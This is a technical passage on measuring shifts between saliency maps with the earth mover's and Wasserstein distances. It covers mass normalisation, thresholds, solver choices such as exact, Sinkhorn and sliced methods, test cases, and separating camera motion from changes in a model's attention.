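The other condition is that no mass leaves the frame. If map A shifts by 6 cells, half its mass lands in cell 8 and the other half leaves the frame. After rescaling to a total of one, all the mass is in cell 8, and the EMD from A is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, slightly less than the real shift. The EMD can also be larger than the real shift. If a map with half its mass in cell 2 and half in cell 7 shifts right by 2, the mass from cell 7 leaves the frame, the rescaled map has everything in cell 4, and the EMD is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The centre of mass moves left, from 4.5 to 4, although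 everything in the scene moved right.

The EMD is sensitive to translation, so switching to it does not remove the effect of camera motion. It grows in proportion to the shift, whereas the pixel-by-pixel measures level off. In the cup example, the EMD is 149 pixels both when the camera pans and the saliency stays on the cup (case B) and when the camera is still and the saliency jumps to the door (case C). It is zero in cases A and D. The advantage of the EMD is that its score has a known meaning, so it is at least possible to remove the part that the camera caused.

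### When the centre of mass would have done as well

The EMD between any two maps is at least the distance between their centres of mass, even when one map is not a shifted copy of the other. It equals that distance whenever some plan moves all the mass in one direction, even if some of it travels further than the rest. For example, the EMD from map A to a map with half its mass in cell 4 and half in cell 7 is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, and the centre also moves 3 cells. The EMD is worth the extra computation only when mass has to move in different directions. If half the saliency on the cup moves 149 pixels left and half moves 149 pixels right, for instance, the centre stays where it is, but the EMD is 149 pixels.

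Cohen and Guibas used the bound to speed up colour searches. Their method rejects an image without computing the EMD if the centre of its colour distribution is too far from the query's. With a sunset photograph as the query, this rule eliminated 19,622 of 20,000 images. With a landscape of trees, grass, water and sky, it eliminated only 9,571, because widely spread colours have an average near the middle of the colour space, close to the averages of other images. Saliency maps probably behave the same way, with the centre capturing most of the information in a single compact patch but much less when saliency is scattered over several objects.

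Like the centre of mass, the EMD understates a movement when some of the saliency stays in place. Suppose a wrist camera sees the gripper at the bottom of every image, with 40 per cent of the saliency on the gripper and 60 per cent on a cup directly above it in the image. The camera turns and the cup moves 149 pixels sideways in the image, while the gripper stays in place because it turns with the camera. The EMD is 0.6 × 149 ≈ 89 pixels, the same as the shift of the centre of mass.

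### Separating movement from change of shape

W2 has a property that W1 lacks: its square splits exactly into a part for the movement of the centre of mass and a part for everything else. Let a and b be the centres of mass of the two maps, and write each position as the centre plus an offset, xᵢ = a + uᵢ and yⱼ = b + wⱼ. Then expand the squared distance:

‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖² = ‖b − a‖² + 2(b − a)·(wⱼ − uᵢ) + ‖wⱼ − uᵢ‖².

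Now average over any plan. The first term is the same for every pair, so it comes out as ‖b − a‖². The middle term vanishes, because offsets from a centre of mass average to zero. Only the last term depends on the plan, and minimising it is the W2 problem for the two maps after sliding each one so that its centre is at the origin. Therefore

W2² = (distance between the centres)² + (W2 of the centred maps)².

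*Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) calls this decomposition classical, and a lemma in *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023) contains the same derivation in a more general form. The two parts combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Moving A to the map with mass in cells 4 and 7 has a squared cost of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10. The centres are 3 apart, which accounts for 9, and once both maps are centred, each half of the mass still has to move 1 cell, which accounts for the other 1. Map C is also 3 from A by the EMD, but its squared cost splits into 9 + 0 because C has the same shape as A.

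The second part, called the shape term in the table below, is also the lowest W2 that sliding one map over the other can reach, which happens when their centres line up. *Fast Optimal Transport through Sliced Wasserstein Generalized Geodesics* (2023) states that shifting the maps changes W2² by an amount that depends only on the shifts and the centres, so corrections can be tested without solving the transport problem again. For example, if a map is slid back by 140 of the 149 pixels between the centres, the new W2² is 9² plus the square of the same shape term.

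The values below were calculated for invented maps and are in pixels. The blobs are round Gaussians with a standard deviation of 20 pixels unless otherwise noted, and a "spot" has all its mass at one point.

| Change | Between centres | Shape term | W2 | W1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blob slides 149 pixels | 149 | 0 | 149 | 149 |
| Blob on the cup after a 25° pan, with perspective | 150 | 5 | 150 | 150 |
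| Blob doubles in width and stays in place | 0 | 28 | 28 | 25 |
| 60% moves 149 pixels, 40% stays (cup and gripper, as spots) | 89 | 73 | 115 | 89 |
| Spot splits, half moving 149 left and half 149 right | 0 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The perspective row is included because a real pan stretches the image slightly as well as shifting it. A pinhole camera stretches an object 25 degrees off its axis by a factor of 1/cos² 25° ≈ 1.22 horizontally and 1/cos 25° ≈ 1.10 vertically. If the saliency stretches with the cup, the blob ends up about 24 pixels wide and 22 high instead of 20 by 20. This changes the shape term by 5 pixels, which hardly matters compared with a movement of 150 pixels.

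The name "shape" is slightly misleading, because this term also increases when parts of the map move relative to each other. In the row with the gripper, neither spot changes shape, but the term is 73 pixels because the two spots have moved relative to each other. Changing the camera's position has a similar effect on the whole scene, since near objects shift further across the image than distant ones.

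More importantly, the shape term is zero in both case B and case C, so it can't distinguish them. Centring the maps removes any shift, whether the camera caused it or the model switched to another object. With only the shape term, small pans would not affect the comparison, but we would also miss a complete switch from the cup to the door.

The split also depends on having accurate centres. *Centering noisy images with application to cryo-EM* (Heimowitz, Sharon and Singer, 2020) shows that in very noisy microscope images of molecules, the centre of mass drifts towards the middle of the image as the noise increases. Background saliency has the same effect, so some of the movement is counted as a change of shape.

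### Why W1 has no such split

It would be convenient to do the same with W1, which is what most people mean by the EMD. Unfortunately no formula can recover W1 from the distance between the centres and the W1 of the centred maps. One counterexample is enough to prove it. Start with all the mass in cell 3 of the eight-cell row and compare two possible second maps:

- half the mass in cell 3 and half in cell 5;
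- a quarter in cell 2, half in cell 4 and a quarter in cell 6.

Both maps have their centre at cell 4, so the centre moves by 1 from the starting map, which has all its mass in cell 3. In both, the mass lies on average 1 cell from the centre, so the W1 of the centred maps is also 1. But the W1 from the starting map is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the map in cells 3 and 5, and 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 for the map in cells 2, 4 and 6. In general, the distance between the centres and the W1 of the centred maps only bound the W1 of the original maps. It is at least the distance between the centres and at most the sum of the two, so here it must lie between 1 and 2.

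Sliding the maps until W1 is as small as possible doesn't necessarily line up their centres of mass. Cohen and Guibas show that, for a fixed transport plan, the best slide under squared distances is the mean of the individual moves, while under plain distances it is their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Suppose three-quarters of the mass is in cell 2 and moves 2 cells, while the remaining quarter is in cell 3 and moves 5. The mean move is 2.75 and the median is 2. Sliding the second map back by 2 leaves a W1 of 0.75, because a quarter of the mass still has to move 3 cells. Sliding it back by 2.75 leaves a W1 of 1.125, and none of the mass lines up.

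In this example the median is more useful because it recovers the movement that most of the mass shared, but finding it requires a search. Cohen and Guibas alternate between finding the best plan for the current slide and the best slide for the current plan. The transport cost never increases between rounds, and in their preliminary experiments the search usually converged in three to five rounds, but it can stop at a slide that isn't the best one.

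W1 is also less sensitive than W2 to a small amount of mass moving far. If 1 per cent of the mass moves 300 pixels and the rest stays put, W1 is 0.01 × 300 = 3 pixels, while W2 is √(0.01 × 300²) = 30 pixels. Most saliency maps have some faint noise far from the object, so W1 seems the better default for a single overall number. W2 is also worth computing when the split is of interest.

### Choosing the ground distance

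The distances so far have been in pixels, which are simple to use and require no knowledge of the camera. But a pixel doesn't represent the same distance in every image. Halving the resolution, for example, halves every EMD. Dividing the EMD by the image diagonal (800 pixels for a 640 × 480 image) removes this dependence on resolution for images with the same field of view.

Coarse maps are harder to handle because the jumps at cell borders affect the EMD too. Rubner and colleagues found a similar problem with colour histograms. When they searched for images of horses, two bin-by-bin measures did better than the EMD with coarse histograms, but the EMD did better than all the other measures with fine ones. Their explanation is that distances between the centres of large bins are less meaningful.

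Visual angle is the natural alternative for a camera that turns. With the 320-pixel focal length of the cup example, a point x pixels to the right of the image centre and y pixels above it lies in the direction (x, y, 320), and the ground distance is the angle between two such directions. A 10-degree pan moves an object by 56 pixels if it starts at the image centre, but by 96 pixels if it goes from 35 to 45 degrees off the axis. Both movements are 10 degrees if the object is at camera height. Objects higher up or lower down move by a smaller angle (about 22 degrees for a 25-degree pan, if the object is 30 degrees above the horizontal). If a pan is the only thing that changes the map, and nothing leaves the frame, the EMD in degrees therefore can't exceed the angle of the pan, while the EMD in pixels has no such limit.

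Measuring distance as an angle also makes it easier to compare set-ups. One degree was about 35 pixels for the eye tracker that Bylinskii and colleagues used, but it is between 5 and 6 pixels at the centre of the invented camera's image, so 40 pixels is roughly one degree for the eye tracker and seven for the camera. However, converting pixels to angles requires the focal length. The angle between two directions also isn't a norm on the image plane, so the lower-bound proof and the W2 split hold only approximately, for small regions.

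A third option is to cap the ground distance, so that moving mass further than a threshold T costs no more than T. This is meant to keep small amounts of distant mass from dominating the result. Rubner and colleagues used a smooth version, 1 − e^(−αd), which rises towards 1 as the distance d grows, and proved that it is still a metric. But for their searches of real photographs they went back to the plain distance, which was faster and found more of the relevant images.

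A cap has a drawback for saliency maps, because the score levels off again beyond the threshold. With T = 100 pixels, a compact patch gets the same score for any move much longer than 100 pixels. In the limit where every move counts as distance 1, however short, the EMD equals the total variation, which compares the maps pixel by pixel.

A cap on the ground distance can also make the earth mover's distance smaller than the shift, even when the shift is no longer than the cap. With a cap of 3 cells in the eight-cell example, the distances from A to B, C and D become 1, 2.5 and 3. C is 3 cells from A, but its distance is 2.5 because the optimal plan now sends cell 2 to cell 6, a move of 4 cells that counts as 3, and cell 3 to cell 5, a move of 2.

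The ground distance can include more than position. In one set of searches, Rubner and colleagues described each pixel by three colour values and two image coordinates, and computed the distance from all five, with a weight λ on position. One could do the same with saliency by giving each bit of mass the colour of the image beneath it. With a small λ, moving saliency from a white cup to the same cup elsewhere in the frame would add little to the distance, while moving it to a brown door would add a lot. This would distinguish case B from case C, which distance in pixels can't do. It would fail if the door were also white or if the cup passed into shadow.

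## Preparing the maps and computing the distance

The EMD requires two grids of non-negative numbers with the same total, and raw saliency maps rarely meet these conditions. Gradient maps contain negative scores, Grad-CAM maps are sometimes empty, and two maps from the same model almost never have the same sum. The steps that turn raw scores into masses can change the result more than the choice of algorithm, so it is best to choose them before looking at any distances.

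### Signed scores

The meaning of a negative score depends on the method. In a perturbation map with signed scores, it usually means that hiding that part of the image raised the output, so the pixels there were evidence against the answer. In a gradient map, it means that brightening the pixel would lower the output. A model that recognises a dark cup on a pale tablecloth may therefore have negative gradients all over the cup, even though the cup is the reason for its answer.

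We can take absolute values, keep only the positive part, or compute one distance for the positive scores and another for the negative ones. In these invented examples, the cup and the door are 149 pixels apart, as before, and a lamp is 100 pixels beyond the door. We scale each map to sum to one before computing the distances, which are in pixels.

| Change | Absolute values | Positive part | Positive and negative separately |
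| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole map shifts by 50 pixels | 50 | 50 | 50 and 50 |
| +5 on the cup and −5 on the door swap places | 0 | 149 | 149 and 149 |
| +6 stays on the cup, −4 moves from the door to the lamp | 40 | 0 | 0 and 100 |

Absolute values are suitable for measuring *where* the model's reliance lies. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses them for a related measure, the share of a map's mass inside a target region, because that measure tests the location of the scores, not the direction of their effect. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, also take absolute values before computing the EMD. But as the second row shows, absolute values can hide a complete reversal in how the objects affect the output. The positive part is a better choice if a positive score means support for the answer, but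 for a raw gradient it usually doesn't.

Computing separate distances for the positive and negative scores loses the least information, but each set has to be normalized by its own total. If the negative scores add up to only 1 per cent of the positive ones, the distance for the negative scores may be mostly noise.

Peyré and Cuturi show that W1 depends only on the difference between two maps, and that it remains valid for maps with negative values as long as their totals match. In effect, it moves the first map's positive mass plus the second's negative mass onto the second's positive mass plus the first's negative mass. This is mathematically correct but measures shifts badly. Suppose a map has +1 at column 100 and −1 at column 110, and both move 100 pixels to the right. The optimal plan cancels each +1 against the −1 next to it, so the total distance is 10 + 10 = 20. It would also be 20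 after a shift of 300 pixels. The score levels off as the shift grows, which is the fault of pixel-by-pixel measures that the EMD was supposed to avoid.

### Scaling and overall strength

Dividing each map by its sum gives both maps a total of one, but it removes the overall strength of the saliency. If every score falls to a tenth of its former value, the scaled map doesn't change and the EMD is zero. Saving the two totals and reporting their ratio next to the distance takes almost no extra work. The ratio is meaningful only if both maps come from the same model and method and explain the same output.

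Nishankar and colleagues instead took absolute values and then applied min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. This puts signed gradient maps and positive Grad-CAM-type maps on a common scale, but it doesn't give them equal mass. If we then divide each map by its sum, the division by the range cancels out and only the subtraction still has an effect. The subtraction can remove most of the background from a coarse map, but it barely changes a gradient map with thousands of pixels, because the smallest absolute score there is already nearly zero.

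Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which can leave a map that is zero everywhere and can't be normalised, because its sum is zero. Some programs add a small constant to every pixel to prevent the division error. An empty map then becomes uniform, and its EMD from a spot at the centre of a 640 × 480 image is about 216 pixels. This distance reflects the size of the image and gives no information about the model. It is safer to record any pair with an empty map as undefined and count how often that happens.

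Nearly flat maps are more dangerous because they produce plausible numbers. The EMD between two of them is small wherever the camera points, which can be mistaken for stability. One warning comes from Nishankar and colleagues, who found that attention rollout maps were very stable even though their peaks were hardly better than a random point at finding the object. A quick test for flatness is to divide a map's peak by its mean, which gives 1 for a perfectly flat map.

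### Dilution by a diffuse background

Suppose that a share b of each map's mass is the same uniform background in both frames, and the rest moves. The background cancels in the difference between the maps, and because W1 depends only on that difference,

W1 = (1 − b) × (W1 of the parts that moved).

If b = 0.6 and the rest of the map slides 20 pixels, W1 is 0.4 × 20 = 8 pixels. If b = 0.95, a 149-pixel jump from the cup to the door gives a W1 of only about 7 pixels. W2 has no such exact rule, but in the 20-pixel example it is at most √0.4 × 20 ≈ 12.6 pixels, because one possible transport plan leaves the background in place.

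A background of this size can be invisible in a coloured overlay. Suppose a gradient map of 640 × 480 pixels contains one round Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the blob's peak. The scores in the blob total about 2,500 times its peak. After we take absolute values, the noise averages 0.8 per cent of the peak, which totals about 2,450 times the peak over 307,200 pixels. About half the mass is therefore noise. Taking the positive part instead keeps only half of the noise, which lowers its share to about a third. The noise differs between frames, but a surplus at one pixel can usually move the short distance to a neighbour, so the noise dilutes the earth mover's distance much as a fixed background does.

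If b is known and equal in both maps, dividing the EMD by 1 − b recovers the movement. When b changes between the maps, the EMD can be large even though nothing has moved. If a spot stays at the centre of a 640 × 480 image while the background's share falls from 0.6 to 0.3, 30 per cent of the mass has to move to the spot from all over the image. It travels an average of 216 pixels, so the EMD is about 65 pixels, eight times the distance for the diluted 20-pixel slide. This sensitivity to b also makes comparing EMDs between explanation methods risky, since some produce much hazier maps than others.

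Results on human fixation maps are consistent with this. Bylinskii and colleagues found that predictions spread over a larger area generally get a worse EMD, because the extra mass has to move. A uniform map scored 6.35, against 3.72 for a blob marking the middle of the image. Gaps in a map matter much less, because the mass next to a gap has only a short way to move to fill it. When they deleted a quarter, half or three-quarters of the more salient pixels, the EMD between the damaged map and the original was only 0.13, 0.16 and 1.09, respectively. The last figure is 17 per cent of the uniform map's score, whereas the Pearson correlation had by then lost half its value. For the EMD, it is therefore more important to deal with haze than with speckle.

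### What a threshold gains and what it hides

The usual way to remove the haze is to set every score below some fraction of the peak to zero before scaling. If that removes exactly the uniform background, the 8 pixels in the example go back to 20. Thresholding also reduces computation. For the noise-free blob with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, a threshold at 10 per cent of the peak keeps 90 per cent of the mass but less than 2 per cent of the pixels, which cuts the number of possible flows by a factor of about 2,800.

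But the faint part of a map isn't always noise. A steering network might rely weakly on the texture of the whole road surface, and the small scores there could add up to a large effect on the output. Thresholding would leave only the lane markings, and the EMD would be zero even if the model had stopped using the road surface.

A threshold can also turn a small change in a score into a large EMD. Suppose the cup and the door are each a single spot. The cup scores 1 in both maps, and the door scores 0.49 in the first and 0.51 in the second. Without a threshold, the door's share of the mass goes from 0.329 to 0.338 and the EMD is 1.3 pixels. If we set everything below half the peak to zero, the door is missing from the first map but has a third of the mass in the second, and the EMD is 50 pixels.

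Subtracting the threshold from the scores above it avoids the jump. The cup then has 0.5 in both maps, the door goes from 0 to 0.01, and the EMD is 2.9 pixels. However, the door now has about 2 per cent of the mass instead of a third, so this version plays down secondary objects even more than the ordinary threshold does. Subtracting the median score is a gentler alternative if more than half of the image is background.

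A threshold set relative to the peak also depends on a single pixel, so one bright outlier in the second frame raises the threshold for the whole frame. Keeping a fixed number of top pixels avoids this, but it labels that many pixels "salient" even in a map of pure noise. No threshold is right in general, so it helps to repeat the comparison with no threshold and with two or three different ones. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the faint part of the map.

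### Resolution

Both maps need the same grid. If their resolutions differ, it is usually better to downsample the finer map, because enlarging the coarser one adds a lot of computation and no information. Downsampling should sum the scores in each block, since keeping only one pixel or the maximum from each block would change each region's share of the total mass.

Moving every pixel's mass to the centre of its block, where blocks are squares of width h, changes the EMD by at most √2 h. This follows from the triangle inequality, because no mass in either map moves further than h/√2. Reducing a 224 × 224 map to 14 × 14 gives blocks 16 pixels wide and an error of at most 23 pixels. The real error is far smaller for smooth maps. For example, when a Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of 8 pixels slides sideways, the EMD is correct to within a tenth of a pixel. The error is serious for isolated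 bright pixels, where a move of one pixel across a block's edge counts as 16.

For signed maps, the order of summing blocks and taking absolute values also matters. Summing first lets random noise cancel, so with 16 × 16 blocks the final background is about 16 times smaller than in the other order. But real positive and negative scores within a block also cancel. In gradient maps these often sit side by side along an object's edge, so taking absolute values first is more cautious.

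### Maps with different totals

Scaling both maps to sum to one is optional. If the raw totals are comparable and their difference matters, there are three common ways to handle the surplus in the larger map.

Rubner and colleagues allow partial matching, in which any surplus score stays where it is and adds nothing to the distance. If the first map has a score of 1 on the cup and the second has 1 on the cup and 1 on the door, the distance is zero, even though the model has started to rely on a second object.

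Pele and Werman's version adds a penalty for the surplus. In the notation used so far, it is

min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼdᵢⱼ + |Σᵢ pᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼ| × (largest ground distance),

with the same constraints as partial matching but no division by the amount moved. Bylinskii and colleagues scored fixation maps with this formula. Gide, Dodge and Karam (2016), in *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention*, point out that it equals the ordinary EMD when both totals are one. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, apply it to explanation maps that they treat as probability distributions, so for them the penalty should always be zero. (Anyone who wants to copy the formula should use the one in Gide and colleagues, because the last constraint in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues has a minus sign where a comma belongs.)

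Unbalanced transport replaces the supply and demand constraints with prices. In its simplest form, removing or creating a unit of mass costs λ, and the distance is the minimum of

Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼdᵢⱼ + λ Σᵢ |pᵢ − Σⱼ fᵢⱼ| + λ Σⱼ |qⱼ − Σᵢ fᵢⱼ|.

Other forms use a smoother penalty than the absolute difference. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) treats unbalanced transport as one of several generalised Wasserstein distances. The extra parameter λ, measured in pixels here, limits how far mass moves. Beyond a distance of 2λ, deleting mass and creating new mass at the destination gives a smaller result than moving it. For two maps with equal totals, the result is therefore the same as the EMD with its ground distance capped at 2λ.

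The table compares these options for three invented changes on a 640 × 480 image, where the largest ground distance is about 800 pixels. In each case, the first map has a score of 1 on the cup and 0 elsewhere.

| Second map | Both scaled to one | Partial matching | Surplus penalty | Unbalanced, λ = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 on the door | 149 | 149 | 149 | 100 |
| 1 on the cup and 1 on the door | 75 | 0 | 800 | 50 |
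| 2 on the cup | 0 | 0 | 800 | 50 |

The surplus penalty mixes strength with position, so doubling the score on the cup counts for more than five times as much as switching to the door. For explanation maps, it seems clearer to scale each map to sum to one and report the totals separately. Unbalanced transport is more attractive when saliency really appears or disappears, as it does at the edge of a moving camera's view, but then the choice of λ must be justified.

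### Exact solutions

Two maps of n cells each have n² possible flows between them, and a standard solver also needs a table of the ground distance for each flow.

| Grid | Cells | Possible flows | Distance table at 8 bytes per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 38,416 | 0.3 megabytes |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 134 megabytes |
| 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 268 million | 2.1 gigabytes |
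| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 2.5 billion | 20 gigabytes |

The network simplex method, a common exact method for the linear programme, starts with any valid plan. It finds a loop of routes along which shifting flow would lower the total cost, shifts as much as possible, and repeats until no such loop is left. The result is the true minimum, apart from rounding. *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures* (Noroozi, 2026) gives the time to compute W1 as n³ log n at best. If n is the number of cells in the map, going from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 multiplies this time by about 34 million.

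An exact solution is still practical for small maps. Gjølbye and colleagues used the solver in the Python Optimal Transport library on images of 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses the same solver. Both papers divide the transport cost by the largest distance between two pixels, but the whitening paper then subtracts the result from one, so a perfect match scores 1 instead of 0.

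W1 has a shortcut that other transport costs lack. Mass crossing the image has to pass through the cells in between, so we only need to find the flows between *neighbouring* cells. *Matricial Wasserstein-1 Distance* (2017) notes that the problem then grows with the number of links between cells instead of the square of the number of cells. On a 224 × 224 grid with links to all eight neighbours, this means about 200,000 flows instead of 2.5 billion. Moving only along these links slightly increases the ground distance in some directions. A move of 30 pixels across and 40 down becomes 30 diagonal steps and 10 straight ones, or 52.4 pixels instead of 50. In the worst direction, the distance is 8 per cent too long.

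We can also avoid this error by solving the dual problem. We assign each location a height, which can change by at most 1 per pixel of distance. The average height under the second map minus the average under the first is then at most W1, and the best choice of heights gives W1 exactly. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) derives this standard result. *A Framework for Wasserstein-1-Type Metrics* (2017) points out that this problem needs variables only on the image grid, which saves a lot of memory, and that the same reduction isn't possible for other transport costs such as W2's.

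### Sinkhorn and its debiased version

Entropic regularisation gives up some accuracy for speed. It minimises

Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼdᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ log(fᵢⱼ / pᵢqⱼ),

where the second term penalises plans that differ from the fully spread-out plan pᵢqⱼ. The parameter ε has the same unit as the ground distance. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this problem with a few lines of code. First compute Kᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/ε), so that short routes get large values. Then multiply each row of K by a factor that makes its sum equal to the supply pᵢ, multiply each column by a factor that makes its sum equal to the demand qⱼ, and repeat until both sets of sums are right. The rescaled table is the plan.

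Each round takes about n² operations. On a regular grid, K depends only on the offset between two cells, so a program can multiply by K with an image blur, without storing the full table.

The spreading also makes the computed distance too high. Map A from the eight-cell example has half its mass in cell 2 and half in cell 3, and its distance from itself should be zero. With ε = 1 cell, the Sinkhorn plan swaps some mass between the two cells, which gives a transport cost of 0.27 cells. With ε = 0.2 cells, the cost is 0.007 cells. However, small values of ε need more rounds and can make numbers too small to represent. With ε = 1 pixel, exp(−800) for opposite corners of a 640 × 480 image becomes zero in ordinary double precision, so the program has to work with logarithms.

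The debiased Sinkhorn divergence subtracts this self-distance. If OT(p, q) is the minimum of the regularised problem, the divergence is

S(p, q) = OT(p, q) − ½ OT(p, p) − ½ OT(q, q).

In *Learning Discrete Abstractions for Visual Rearrangement Tasks Using Vision-Guided Graph Coloring*, Ajith and Chamzas (2025) use earth mover's distance to compare attention maps from a vision transformer. They scale the attention weights to sum to one over the image patches and take the straight-line distance between patch centres as the ground distance.

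The divergence S is zero for identical maps but generally differs from the EMD. Map C is map A shifted by 3 cells, so the EMD between them is 3, but S is 2.62 with ε = 1 and 2.86 with ε = 0.2. With plain distances, S is at most the length of the shift and usually less. With squared distances, the regularised cost between a map and its shifted copy is exactly the map's self-distance plus the squared length of the shift, so S equals that squared length for any ε. A program that has to measure shifts accurately with a large ε should therefore use squared distances and take the square root of S.

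### Sliced distances

The running-total shortcut for a single row of cells is so fast that applying it many times can be worthwhile. *Leveraging Optimal Transport via Projections on Subspaces for Machine Learning Applications* (2023) describes a method that projects every location in the image onto a line, solves the one-dimensional problem, and averages the results over lines in many directions. Each direction requires sorting the projected positions, which takes about n log n operations for n locations. Going from a 14 × 14 map to a 224 × 224 map multiplies the work by about 500, compared with 34 million for the exact solution.

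The sliced distance of order 1 is the average of the one-dimensional W1 values. *Distribution Steering via Sliced Optimal Transport Control* (2026) defines the order 2 version as the square root of the average squared one-dimensional W2 value. Both are lower bounds on the full distance, as is the distance along any single projection. *Sandwich Slice* (2026) states this property for a wider family of projections.

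For a pure shift by a vector v, the factor can be calculated exactly. In a direction at an angle θ to v, the projected map shifts by ‖v‖ |cos θ|. The average of |cos θ| over all directions in the plane is 2/π ≈ 0.64, which is the factor for order 1. Noroozi proves the formula for any number of dimensions (the factor in three is 1/2). For order 2, the average of cos² θ is 1/2, so the factor is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The 149-pixel shift in the cup example therefore gives 95 pixels for order 1 and 105 for order 2.

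Multiplying the order-1 result by π/2 restores the length of a shift, but doesn't work for every change. Suppose half the saliency is 100 pixels to the left of a point and half is 100 pixels to the right, and in the second map the halves are 100 pixels above and below it. The EMD is 141 pixels. The sliced distance is 53, and multiplying by π/2 only raises it to 83, because the two maps are identical when projected onto a diagonal line.

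In two dimensions, evenly spaced directions are more accurate than random ones. With 8 evenly spaced directions, the factor for a shift is within 1.3 per cent of 2/π whichever way the map moves. With 50 random directions, the typical error is about 7 per cent.

The comparison of methods below assumes two maps with n cells and uses the plain distance as the cost. L is the number of directions, and d is the length of a pure shift.

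| Method | Work | Identical maps | Pure shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact linear programme | about n³ log n | 0 | d |
| Flow between eight neighbours | about 4n unknown flows | 0 | d to 1.08d |
| Sinkhorn | about n² per round | above 0 | d or more |
| Debiased Sinkhorn | three Sinkhorn problems | 0 | at most d |
| Sliced, order 1 | about L × n log n | 0 | 0.64d |

For maps of 14 × 14 cells or fewer, there is little reason to use anything but the exact solution. For larger maps, summing cells into blocks and solving exactly is often easier to interpret than a full-resolution approximation, because the error has a known limit in pixels.

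### A procedure and its checks

The following pseudocode lists the steps in order, using square blocks and the exact EMD. The sign rule, block width, threshold and limits should stay the same for every pair of maps in a study.

```
input: maps A and B from the same model, method and output
choose once: block width h, threshold t (0 for none),
             smallest total T_min, smallest peak-to-mean ratio r

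for each map S in (A, B):
    S = absolute value of S      # or run once for each sign
    S = sum of S over h × h blocks
    T = total of S
    if T < T_min or max(S) < r × mean(S):
        report "no usable map" and stop
    S = max(S − t × max(S), 0)
    kept = total of S / T
    S = S / total of S
    save S, T and kept

d[i, j] = distance in original pixels between block centres i and j
EMD = minimum transport cost from A to B under d
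report EMD, both totals T, both shares kept, h and t
```

A few synthetic maps will catch most programming errors. They can be made by placing a compact blob in the middle of an empty image, so that no mass reaches the edge, and moving it by a whole number of blocks.

| Test | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| A map against itself | 0 (above 0 for plain Sinkhorn) |
| The same map multiplied by 10 | 0 after scaling |
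| The two maps in reverse order | the same distance |
| A shift of 30 pixels across and 40 down | 50 |
| The same shift, sliced distance of order 1 | 50 × 2/π ≈ 31.8 |
| The same shift, sliced distance of order 2 | 50/√2 ≈ 35.4 |
| A 20-pixel shift over an unchanged uniform background with 60 per cent of the mass | 8 (W1, with no threshold) |

The shift test is the most useful one. Gide and colleagues write the EMD in terms of the "histograms" of two saliency maps, and each bin has to be a location. If a program counts how many pixels have each brightness, it discards their positions, and every shift gives a distance of zero. Some library functions for one-dimensional data do this when given two flattened images. If the program uses the pixel's index in the flattened image as its position, moving one pixel down a 640-pixel-wide image counts as a distance of 640.

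Testing horizontal and vertical shifts separately is also worthwhile. When a 14 × 14 attention grid covers a 640 × 480 pixel image, each cell is about 46 pixels wide and 34 high. A program that measures distance in cells and converts to pixels with a single multiplier will be wrong in at least one direction.

For real maps, the correct EMD isn't known, but it can be bounded. The distance between the centres of mass is a lower bound, and so is the value from any valid set of heights in the dual problem. The average distance that mass moves under any plan with the correct row and column sums is an upper bound. If a solver returns both a plan and a set of heights, the error is at most the difference between their values. A Sinkhorn program that stops too early returns a plan whose row and column sums don't match the two maps, so the first check is on those sums. The second is to halve ε and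 see whether the distance changes.

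## Separating camera motion from a change of attention

The earth mover's distance (EMD) between two saliency maps combines how far the scene slid across the image with how far the saliency moved within the scene. Computing the distance twice can separate the two movements. We compute the raw distance from the maps as they are, and the compensated distance after moving the saliency in one map to where the same parts of the scene appear in the other image. The pixel values below come from invented examples with the same camera as before (640 pixels wide, focal length 320 pixels).

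### Two distances for four cases

In the cup-and-door example, motion compensation moves the first map's spot from column 320 to column 171 in cases B and D, where the camera pans by 25 degrees, and leaves it where it is in cases A and C.

| Case | What happens | Raw distance | Compensated distance | Distance after lining up the centres of mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | camera still, saliency stays on the cup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
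| B | camera pans, saliency follows the cup | 149 | 0 | 0 |
| C | camera still, saliency moves to the door | 149 | 149 | 0 |
| D | camera pans, saliency stays at the image centre | 0 | 149 | 0 |

Unlike the raw distance, the compensated distance separates the cases correctly. It is zero when the saliency stays on the cup and 149 pixels when it moves to the door. Saliency that stays at a fixed position on the screen typically gives a raw distance near zero and a large compensated distance, as in case D.

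The last column requires no information about the camera, but like the shape term of W2, it leaves out every shift, including the real move from the cup to the door in case C.

Subtracting the camera's shift from the raw distance doesn't work either, because it ignores the direction of the movement. Suppose the camera pans 10 degrees to the right, which moves the cup 56 pixels to the left from the centre. The raw distance is 56 pixels whether the saliency follows the cup or jumps to an object that is now 56 pixels to the right of the centre, but in the second case the compensated distance is 113 pixels. We therefore have to move the map first and then compute the distance.

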